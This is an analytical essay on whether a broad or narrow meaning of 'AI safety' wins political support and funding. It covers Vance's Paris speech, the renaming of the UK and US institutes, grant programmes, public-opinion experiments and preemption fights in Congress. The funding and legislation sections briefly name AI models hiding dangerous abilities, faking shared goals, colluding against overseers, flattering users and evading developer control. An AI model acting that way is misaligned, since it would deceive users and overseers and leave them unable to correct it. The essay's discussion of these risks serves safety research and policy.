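Lazar and Nelson asked for a different kind of breadth in *AI safety on whose terms?*, their 2023 article in *Science*. They observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls for "sociotechnical" safety, which also considers the society around the technology, instead of a narrow technical agenda. At a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024) wrote up, he said that goals such as safety require deep technical work and an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. For instance, a filter that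 stops a model from writing fraudulent emails won't protect people if the company running it switches it off to earn more.

Their argument is about what would make AI safe, so it doesn't depend on winning anyone's respect, but it does bring in politics. Albergotti quotes the article's warning that people use unchecked technologies to pursue "power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". A conservative legislator who accepts testing whether models can help with bioweapons may well object to a definition of safety that includes social justice.

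A broad definition of AI safety can make political enemies if it covers both a danger that almost nobody disputes and a cause that many voters oppose. Opponents of the cause then have a reason to attack the term, and the undisputed work may lose support too. Albergotti heard this worry from someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. The attendee said the broader definition grouped inherently political issues such as content moderation with non-political ones such as bioweapons, and feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI". Albergotti agreed that combining them would expose both to toxic political argument and reduce their chances of success.

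Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, was already attacking the broad use of the term. He told Albergotti that reducing existential risk obviously differed from checking whether enough "Muslim women in headscarves" appeared in generated pictures of car mechanics. He thought the confusion helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Solana didn't dismiss existential risk in these remarks. He complained that other people were using its name, which makes him a good example of an enemy the broad definition created.

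When Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates worried that such incidents hurt the whole AI safety movement, according to Albergotti. The pictures would have embarrassed Google however AI safety was defined. But people had begun to count decisions about ethnicity in generated images as AI safety, so someone who laughed at the pictures had a reason to distrust other work called AI safety.

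Krueger thinks this kind of distrust did spread. He says the Trump administration and technology interests used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He adds that safety researchers had made this easier by making racial and gender bias major targets of their early work on language models. He also cites later studies that found models biased against conservatives, which gave both parties a reason to care about bias. Krueger wants people to take extinction seriously, so he has a motive to blame the label when they don't. Even so, he isn't sure how well the attack worked, and he doesn't think the wider debate is "too poisoned".

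Both arguments can be right, because they are about different parts of the broad definition. Covering engineering problems such as crashes and corrupted data wins the respect, while covering bias and speech makes most of the enemies. Solana did not object to classifiers that tolerate outliers. A term that included the engineering problems but left out the contested social questions might win the respect without making those enemies, though people harmed by biased systems would be worse off.

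Not every social harm divides the parties. Nelson told Albergotti that the issues of young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and worker surveillance "all have some bipartisan support." If she is right, only a fairly small part of the broad definition makes political enemies.

### What Vance objected to

US Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known speech against AI safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". If the breadth of the term had turned him against safety, bias and censorship should be prominent among his reasons.

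JD Vance criticized historically inaccurate AI images in his Paris speech, but mostly as a separate complaint from the one about safety regulation. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began with the growth that AI would bring and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He didn't mention the images until about nine minutes into the fifteen-and-a-half-minute speech, when he described a Black George Washington and female American soldiers in the First World War, without naming Gemini or Google. He blamed "ahistorical social agendas" and concluded that American AI must be free of ideological bias and must not restrict speech. The passage comes straight after his warning about companies that want safety regulation,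 so a listener could easily connect the two, but Vance didn't describe the images as the work of AI safety.

His case against safety rules would be nearly as strong without the pictures. He was also mocking the title of the Bletchley Park conference, which the British government had deliberately focused on frontier AI. Someone who objected only to the broad definition would have had little reason to mock that conference.

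Vance also made distinctions, saying that keeping a predator away from a child online was quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance conceding that not "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance also wanted developers to control ideological bias in their models, though he had different biases in mind from those that worried Nelson.

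Commentators mostly took up the economic argument. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* came closest to combining the two complaints, praising Vance for rejecting regulation that was both precautionary and "speech-limiting". Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, used the occasion to object to the word "safety" itself. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he argued that AI isn't inherently unsafe and that people should talk about responsible AI instead, so a narrower definition of safety would not have satisfied him.

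### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would deal with those issues through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce bias.

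The U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published that day, Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". The statement nevertheless assigned the centre to evaluate commercial models for risks to national security.

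The two documents list the work as follows.

| Risk | UK institute, in Kyle's letter | US centre, in the Commerce statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included | Not mentioned |
| Bias against social groups | Excluded, left to other programmes | Not mentioned |
| Risks from the models themselves, without human direction | Included as a possibility for the future | Not mentioned |
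| Hidden faults in adversaries' AI systems | Not mentioned specifically | Included |

Press reports gave a different impression of the case in the fifth row. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the renamed institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI running amok. In his letter eleven days later, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility that risks would come from the models themselves, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them". The letter is better evidence of official policy, though a list of subjects doesn't show how many people work on each.

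The British government removed the most disputed part of the broad definition and kept the parts that matter most to people who use the narrow one. Bias research lost its place, which should surprise anyone who expected the broad label to hurt catastrophe research. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that a range of harms might go unaddressed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer points out that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on social harms, including bias.

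In the American case, observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks offers some support for each view. The centre would still test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, but the statement refers to "demonstrable risks", a phrase that fits poorly with concern about a disaster that has never happened. The centre would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

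These governments might have dropped the word "safety" even if nobody had stretched it to cover bias, because they had other reasons. Both institutes dated from a previous government, Rishi Sunak's in Britain and Joe Biden's in the United States, and new ministers often rename what they inherit. Both new governments also wanted economic growth. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and on the same day his government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude model in public services. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) connected knowledge of the technology with national leadership and a new era of prosperity. National security mattered as well. Kyle's letter noted that the AI capabilities most relevant to it had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and a security conference was a natural place to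 announce the change.

The order of events also counts against breadth as the main cause. In Nelson's account, the British institute had a narrow conception of safety and the American one a broad one. If breadth had made the word unusable, the American institute should have lost it first, but the British institute lost it more than three months earlier.

Broad use of the word "safety" in America may still have influenced Britain's decision to drop it. Meyer thought that Britain was falling into line with Trump, and noted that it had also declined to sign the Paris summit declaration that same week. If American usage had damaged the word in Washington, a British government that wanted good relations had a reason to drop it, however narrow its own institute was. This explanation is plausible, and ministers' public statements can't rule it out, but it makes breadth only one of several causes,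 and an indirect one. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that breadth did more to determine which work the British government gave up than whether either government kept the word.

### The narrow meaning has enemies too

Critics ridiculed the narrow meaning before the argument about woke AI began. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* recalls that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its mock "Luddite award" to a loose group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The foundation accused them of "feverish hand-wringing" about an AI apocalypse. This was in the mid-2010s, around the time safety researchers adopted the broader term. Roughly a decade later, Vance also complained about "hand-wringing" over safety.

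The usual insult for this outlook is now "doomerism". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who had told them that their company's work would destroy the world. They treated Yudkowsky as the central figure of the safety community, and the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom. They complained that the book did not provide evidence for the claim in its title. Removing bias from the definition of AI safety would not answer that objection. It would make the objection harder to avoid, because researchers concerned only with extinction would have no car crashes or corrupted data to show a sceptic.

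A narrow term therefore replaces some enemies with others. It may reduce hostility from people who dislike rules about speech but increase it from people who want observable evidence. The second group may be easier to persuade, since a serious incident would provide that evidence, but people who want to prevent catastrophe should not plan to wait for one.

The people who broadened the term around 2015 wanted respectable cover for a fear that sounded absurd. They need less cover now, at least when they talk to governments. In May 2023 the New York Times ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction', Industry Leaders Warn", on an article that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite. Meyer lists loss of control over a superintelligent AI among the original concerns of Britain's institute, and Kyle raised a version of it with Parliament in a letter mainly about bombs, hackers and fraud. A July 2026 letter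 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and that September the White House had an Accord on Super Intelligence. Neither title mentions "safety" or a more respectable concern such as self-driving cars. But titles only show what people are willing to say in public, and "super intelligence" could just as easily refer to a prize as to a danger.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved from academic departments to AI companies and better-funded non-profits, where colleagues' doubts about extinction matter less. Researchers who stay in academia still need reviewers to accept their papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety when they assembled their 2026 sample. A doctoral student who fears extinction and needs publications therefore still has a practical reason to write about robustness.

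## Does a broad term bring more money and attention to extreme risks?

Supporters of a broad definition of AI safety hope that it will attract funders who would never pay for research on extinction, as well as many people like a doctoral student who fears extinction but writes about robustness. Such a student makes the field bigger but does not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. Opponents expect a broad definition to reduce the share of the field that works on catastrophe. Both sides can be right, because the field can grow while that share shrinks.

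### The break-even share

For someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, a broad definition pays if

new total × new share > old total × old share

where the share is the part of the field's resources that goes to catastrophic risk.

Suppose a narrowly defined field has 100 units of money and spends 90 of them on catastrophic risk. Under a broad definition, the field has 300 units and spends 25%, or 75 units, on catastrophic risk. It has three times the money but spends a sixth less on catastrophic risk. The broad field would have to spend 30% to match the original 90 units. At 35% it would spend 105 units, and people worried about catastrophe would have no reason to mind that the share had fallen from 90%.

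This calculation counts all the other work as useless against catastrophe, which undervalues it. A method developed to detect unusual inputs to hospital software might also help catch a dangerous agent. Suppose each unit of other work does one-tenth as much against catastrophe as a unit of direct work.

| | Narrow field | Broad field |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Direct work on catastrophic risk | 90 | 75 |
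| Other work | 10 | 225 |
| Value against catastrophe if other work is useless | 90 | 75 |
| Value against catastrophe if other work is one-tenth as useful | 91 | 97.5 |

The broad field now comes out ahead, even though the grants are the same. The two fields are equal when other work is about 7% as useful as direct work. Two people could therefore agree on where every dollar went but disagree on whether breadth had helped, because one thought other work was 5% as useful as direct work and the other thought it was 10%. It is hard to imagine a study precise enough to settle that disagreement.

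Other work could also do harm. A technique that helps a robot plan reliably in an unfamiliar building may help a future agent plan things nobody wants. If each unit of other work undid a tenth of a unit of direct work, the narrow field would be worth 89 units and the broad one 52.5.

To settle the question for a real case, researchers would first have to estimate how big the field would have been under the other definition. Comparing budgets before and after a change of definition can't show this, because the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 would probably have drawn money to AI safety whatever the term covered. Better evidence would come from asking a funder what it would have paid for if the programme had covered only catastrophe, and asking applicants what they would have worked on without the grant. They would also have to identify which grants funded work on extreme risks, and decide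 whether an interpretability project counts because of its method or only if its leaders want to prevent a catastrophe. Finally, they would have to estimate how much the other projects help with extreme risks, perhaps by tracing which of their techniques researchers on catastrophic risk later borrowed.

### What the National Science Foundation paid for

A programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, allows a rough version of this calculation. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post announcing the call on the forum LessWrong, said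 that the call followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential.

The call covered a broad range of harms, and NSF listed healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles among the settings where safety mattered. It also left room for work on catastrophic risks. NSF wanted systems that could withstand rare extreme events and "unknown unknowns", and said that safety might require researchers to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. Its examples of silent failure included a system that competently achieves an unintended objective, which could describe a misaligned superintelligence. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work to stop someone extracting bioweapon instructions from a model.

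In October 2023 NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects. Nine concern self-driving cars, robots, power systems or general methods for learning safely in unfamiliar conditions. The other two concern generative AI. Researchers at Harvard proposed mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, in a project whose title ends "Near and Long Term". A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to verify the behaviour of AI programs that generate sequences, hoping to prevent discrimination and to align systems with human values. None of the 11 summaries mentions catastrophic risk.

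Suppose Open Philanthropy could have spent its $5 million entirely on direct work against catastrophe, and the other $15 million would otherwise have done nothing to prevent one. To match that, the programme had to spend at least a quarter of its $20 million on such work, unless its other projects also helped. If both generative AI projects count, all 11 projects cost the same, and the second round resembled the first, the share was 18%, or about $3.6 million. The other projects then needed to be at least 8% as useful as direct work to make up the difference. If only the Harvard project counts, they needed to be about 18% as useful.

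These figures overstate the amount of work on catastrophe by including projects simply because they concern generative AI. But they may miss other relevant projects, since short public summaries leave out a great deal, and an academic who fears extinction has reasons not to say so in an application to a government agency. Open Philanthropy may also have had goals that a list of projects can't show, such as making safety a normal subject for computer scientists at American universities.

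The second round seems to have resembled the first. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for grantees and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, both rounds selected work on autonomous systems that incorporate learning, and most grantees came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. NSF required every applicant to state precisely what safety meant for the system, list the assumptions about its environment, and validate the guarantee, which people in those fields already knew how to do. An engineer can meet these requirements for a drone that must not hit the ceiling, but it is much harder for a language model that might deceive its developers, because nobody knows how to write down the property to be guaranteed. So the rules for applicants probably reduced the share for catastrophic risk at least as much as the word "safe"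 did.

The workshop may have helped to correct this. Its organisers invited researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing because they thought the grantees' fields were not enough, and one working group discussed attacks on AI agents, a subject outside NSF's original call. Participants also agreed that the same action could be an inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another. One of their examples of how context matters was a robot that spills water in a lab or in the home of someone who needs care. This use of "catastrophic" would complicate any attempt to count research by keyword.

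A commenter on *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* was thrilled that the programme roughly matched a year of global spending on AI safety, which one estimate had put at $10 million to $50 million for 2020. That comparison counts the programme's full budget rather than the share spent on catastrophic risk, and it sets two years of NSF money against one year of everyone else's. On the earlier estimate of that share, the programme spent at most about $1.8 million a year on catastrophic risk.

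### Calls with a list of topics

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million by itself over five months, twice the size of the NSF programme. The 21 eligible research areas include tests of whether models can hide dangerous abilities, experiments on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, and ways to constrain AI systems that might collude against their overseers. The list doesn't include bias, privacy or misinformation. Open Philanthropy said it was motivated by the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody had given them, first at around human level and later far beyond it, and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to that motivation. Nearly all of this money was for extreme risks by stated purpose, although a project on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried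 to prevent) could easily help with ordinary misuse too.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would see gatekeeping in the requirement to connect a proposal with future systems. But the requirement was fairly easy to meet. Applicants began with 300 words, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics. It reported that many researchers had recently moved into safety and done useful work. It also said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. If that was true, good proposals were scarcer than money, and a broad programme that trained people who later turned to catastrophic risk could be worth more than its projects alone. Nobody has shown that NSF's grantees made that move.

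A broad label can also come with a narrow list of topics. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the philanthropy's research priorities. "Trustworthy AI" could cover fairness, privacy and reliable medical software, but most of the questions are about why models learn unintended goals, how to test for such goals when a model may know it is being tested, how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and what happens when many agents interact. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million each and expected to choose the recipients in summer 2026. A conservative senator and a professor of AI ethics could both support "trustworthy AI", and the money would still go mostly to problems that concern people who fear losing control of AI.

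The Schmidt agenda also shows why grants are hard to sort into present harms and catastrophic risks. It classifies sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, as a form of misalignment that already occurs in deployed systems. A study of sycophancy could protect lonely users this year and also help explain why a superhuman system might flatter its overseers. Counting a grant for such a study entirely under either category would misstate the share of funding each receives.

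Governments sometimes fund similar work without calling it "safety". DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and NSF planned a joint forum called AI Forge for 2026, which the grants website Granted AI connects with interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, is also involved. The planned grants range from about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. In June 2026 the agencies were still asking universities about their expertise and national security partnerships, so there were no awards to classify yet.

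The label therefore seems to matter less to the share of funding that goes to extreme risks than who writes the list of topics and who can apply. NSF's "safe" systems were mostly robots and vehicles, while Schmidt's "trustworthy" ones are mostly models with unintended goals. The label may matter more to total funding, because it affects which funders take part. Northwestern University's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced $2.2 million for eight projects at seven institutions, in collaboration with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. This is the kind of new money that supporters of breadth have in mind, but Open Philanthropy planned to spend about 18 times as much.

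Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, doubts that safety is the best label for raising money. He claims that policy organisations that present themselves as safety groups have a narrow pool of funders, and that the pool is much larger and more diverse for those that present themselves as partisan or as focused on a specific area such as security or labour. He gives no figures. If he is right, a group that wants to prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism would raise more by calling itself a biosecurity group than by persuading everyone to broaden "AI safety", and its money would not have to come through a field with other priorities.

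### How effort and concern divide

The invented narrow field spent 90% of its money on catastrophic risk, but real fields with a narrow label may devote a much smaller share to it. The share was little more than 1% in Silva and Oduro's strict count of conference papers. The lower the narrow field's share, the smaller the share a broad field needs to match its spending on catastrophic risk. If the narrow field in the example had spent only 40% on catastrophic risk, the broad field would match it by spending about 13%.

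*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and its results suggest how a broad field might divide its resources. Asked which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. No risk came close to a majority. If every expert made three choices and a fund divided its money in proportion to them, weapons and cyberattacks would get about 9% and dangerous capabilities about 7%. Adding the centralisation of power, which could also become catastrophic, brings the total for the three to about 24%.

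That is below the 30% that the broad field needed in the original example, but the experts were saying what worried them, not allocating grants. Many cyberattacks aren't catastrophic, and several of the less popular risks might be. The question also covered only the period to 2030, so someone who expects a dangerous superintelligence in 2035 had a reason to choose something else. A count of spending by type of harm, across governments, companies and philanthropies, would be far more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

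### Does one worry crowd out another?

Money spent on one AI risk can't be spent on another, but attention to one might increase attention to others. A person who reads about biased software, for example, may become more worried about AI in general, including its extreme risks. Complaints about distraction usually come from people who work on present harms, who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms.

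Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

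Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the only sign of distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

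This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, but it doesn't show much about whether attention to bias and deepfakes dilutes concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi report no test of that, although they had a group that read only about immediate risks and also asked it about existential risks. Their data are in a public archive, so another researcher could make the comparison without recruiting anybody, though nobody appears to have published it.

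Even a clear result in that direction would leave the question of money open, because participants in these experiments could give two risks nine out of ten each, whereas budgets and parliamentary timetables force a choice. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the experiments as support for a general presumption that claims of distraction are false. That presumption is reasonable for what people worry about, but not for how institutions divide a fixed sum. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, concluding that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

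Present harms may draw more attention than extreme risks when the two compete directly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which every story about AI harm raised readers' concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones. The researchers attributed the difference to how vivid readers found the stories. Present harms already have identifiable victims, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself, while the victims of a future catastrophe cannot yet be identified.

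*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found a similar pattern. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and take existential risk seriously themselves. They recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for rules that would also reduce larger risks. The test did not measure what people who respond to a message about children will later think about extinction.

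They also report that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure has held steady. It might have fallen as stories about job losses and deepfakes spread if present harms were drawing concern away from extreme ones, but warnings about extinction spread over the same years and could have offset such an effect. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. The suicides seem to have brought new attention to AI regulation, but whether that attention helps with extreme risks will depend on what the regulations cover.

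## What broad political alliances can and cannot do

A broad alliance is a political coalition of groups that have different worries about AI but act together on a shared demand. A parent who started following AI regulation after reading about a chatbot and a suicide may never worry about extinction, but she has a vote and a reason to want AI companies restrained. Advocates of a broad alliance want to combine her vote with those of musicians, teachers and warehouse workers. People who fear catastrophe hope the coalition will win restraints that also reduce the dangers they care about most.

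### Many harms from the same companies

The argument for a broad alliance has three steps:

1. A few companies build the most capable AI models, and many different harms begin with their decisions about what to train, how long to test and when to release.
2. A rule that restrains those decisions can therefore reduce several harms at once.
3. Groups that would never agree on which harm is worst can all support that rule, and together they may have enough votes to win it.

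Suppose a company releases a chatbot after a week of testing. A mother fears that it will encourage her son to hurt himself, a bank fears that criminals will use it to impersonate customers, and a biologist fears that it will help someone culture a pathogen. All three have reason to want longer testing and to make the company pay for any harm it causes.

Union leaders often argue this way. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union listed harms to workplaces, children, schools, hospitals, communities and democracy, and blamed "a handful of billionaires" for putting profit first. MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), blaming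 Big Tech companies that "break American communities". Groups worried about extinction have also joined campaigns led by others. The Future of Life Institute signed a letter to Congress about workers' rights and discrimination, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

That letter, which is about how employers use AI, also exposes a weakness in the first step. A warehouse can buy software for timing its workers from a small firm that has never trained a large model, and a rule for the biggest developers would affect neither company. The second step has a weakness too, because an age limit might protect the mother's son but would do nothing about the pathogen. Groups with different worries may therefore need different remedies even when they share an opponent.

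### When members mean different things

The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the idea of a conflationary alliance, a group held together by a word that its members understand differently, in a 2023 LessWrong essay about the word "consciousness". He had asked people what they meant by it and received very different answers, including introspection and the ability to feel pleasure and pain. They could still agree that consciousness matters morally, because each used the word for something they valued. Members of such an alliance have a reason to leave the word vague, since a precise definition would show some of them that they had been supporting something else.

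The worry about AI safety is similar. A union and a group that fears extinction might both campaign for "safe AI" and find out that they want different things only when someone drafts a law. The union might want limits on workplace surveillance, while the other group wants tests for deception by models. If one group has better lawyers or more money, the law may include only that group's demands.

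A broad alliance can unite around a single precise demand without relying on a vague term. The campaign against a ban on state AI laws did this, and its members were open about their different worries.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Preemption, when a federal law takes away states' power to legislate on the same matter, usually replaces state rules with federal ones. This moratorium was an extreme form of preemption because it would have put almost nothing in their place.

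Its opponents had little else in common. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, and other unions told senators in June that the ban would leave communities unable to protect workers and the public from harmful uses of AI. Republican governors defended their states' right to legislate. Groups that feared catastrophe had reason to join because state legislators were considering bills on the most capable models and Congress had passed none. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes the alliance as "almost impossibly broad", including people who in 2016 would have been at the Democratic convention and others who would have been on the editorial board of Breitbart News, a right-wing website.

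Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years. On 30 June the AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that this version was "dangerously worse than the original" and asked them to remove the ban entirely. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the same day, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

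The margin is poor evidence of the alliance's strength, because Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Blackburn's change of mind is better evidence, because the compromise depended on her support and the children and creators she mentioned were among the alliance's causes. But she represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry and had already passed a law against AI imitations of performers' voices, so she may not have needed a coalition to persuade her. Governors and state attorneys general also had a reason to protect their powers, whatever they thought of AI.

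The alliance may have helped most by making politicians aware of the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the package in the House, said in June that she hadn't known it contained the ban and would have voted against the package had she known. If many of her colleagues had missed the ban too, campaigners could have changed votes just by telling them about it.

A similar test came in November 2025, when supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO (2025) opposed them again and reminded representatives of the 99–1 vote. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, also voted by a supermajority to oppose preemption, citing inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and chatbots that had validated teenagers' suicidal impulses. Congress passed the defence bill without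 it. Both defeats are consistent with an effective alliance, but also with legislators disliking taking power from their own states. A test without an alliance would help to separate these explanations, but there hasn't been one.

The alliance had much less influence where no vote in Congress was needed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026, the White House also opposed a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and child protection plans too if many children were likely to use their chatbots, so it offered something to two wings of the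 alliance. The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Why blocking is easier than passing

The opponents of the moratorium never had to decide which harm mattered most. Members of an alliance will help block a proposal if they think it is worse than the present law, and their reasons can differ. A songwriter may oppose the moratorium because it would end a law about imitated voices, and a biosecurity specialist because it would stop California from requiring tests.

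To pass a law, the allies have to agree on a single proposal y that every necessary member thinks is better than q, though the songwriter and the biosecurity specialist may prefer different versions. They now have to discuss how much each would give up for the other's cause, which will be harder the more they disagree about the size of the harms.

Blocking a proposal helps people worried about catastrophe only if current law is better for them than the proposal. This was easy to judge in 2025, when the moratorium would have removed state rules and put almost nothing in their place. But in June 2026, two members of Congress offered federal rules on catastrophic risk in return for preemption.

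### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the bill on 4 June 2026. In the draft text, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster in one of three ways. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must either:

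- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that isn't publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers similar subjects to the narrow definition of AI safety, but it includes harms far smaller than extinction. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations would not obviously meet it, because the harm doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

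The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft and deal with safety incidents. They would also have to manage the risks of models they use only internally. Independent organisations with government licences would audit developers' compliance and assess whether they were doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

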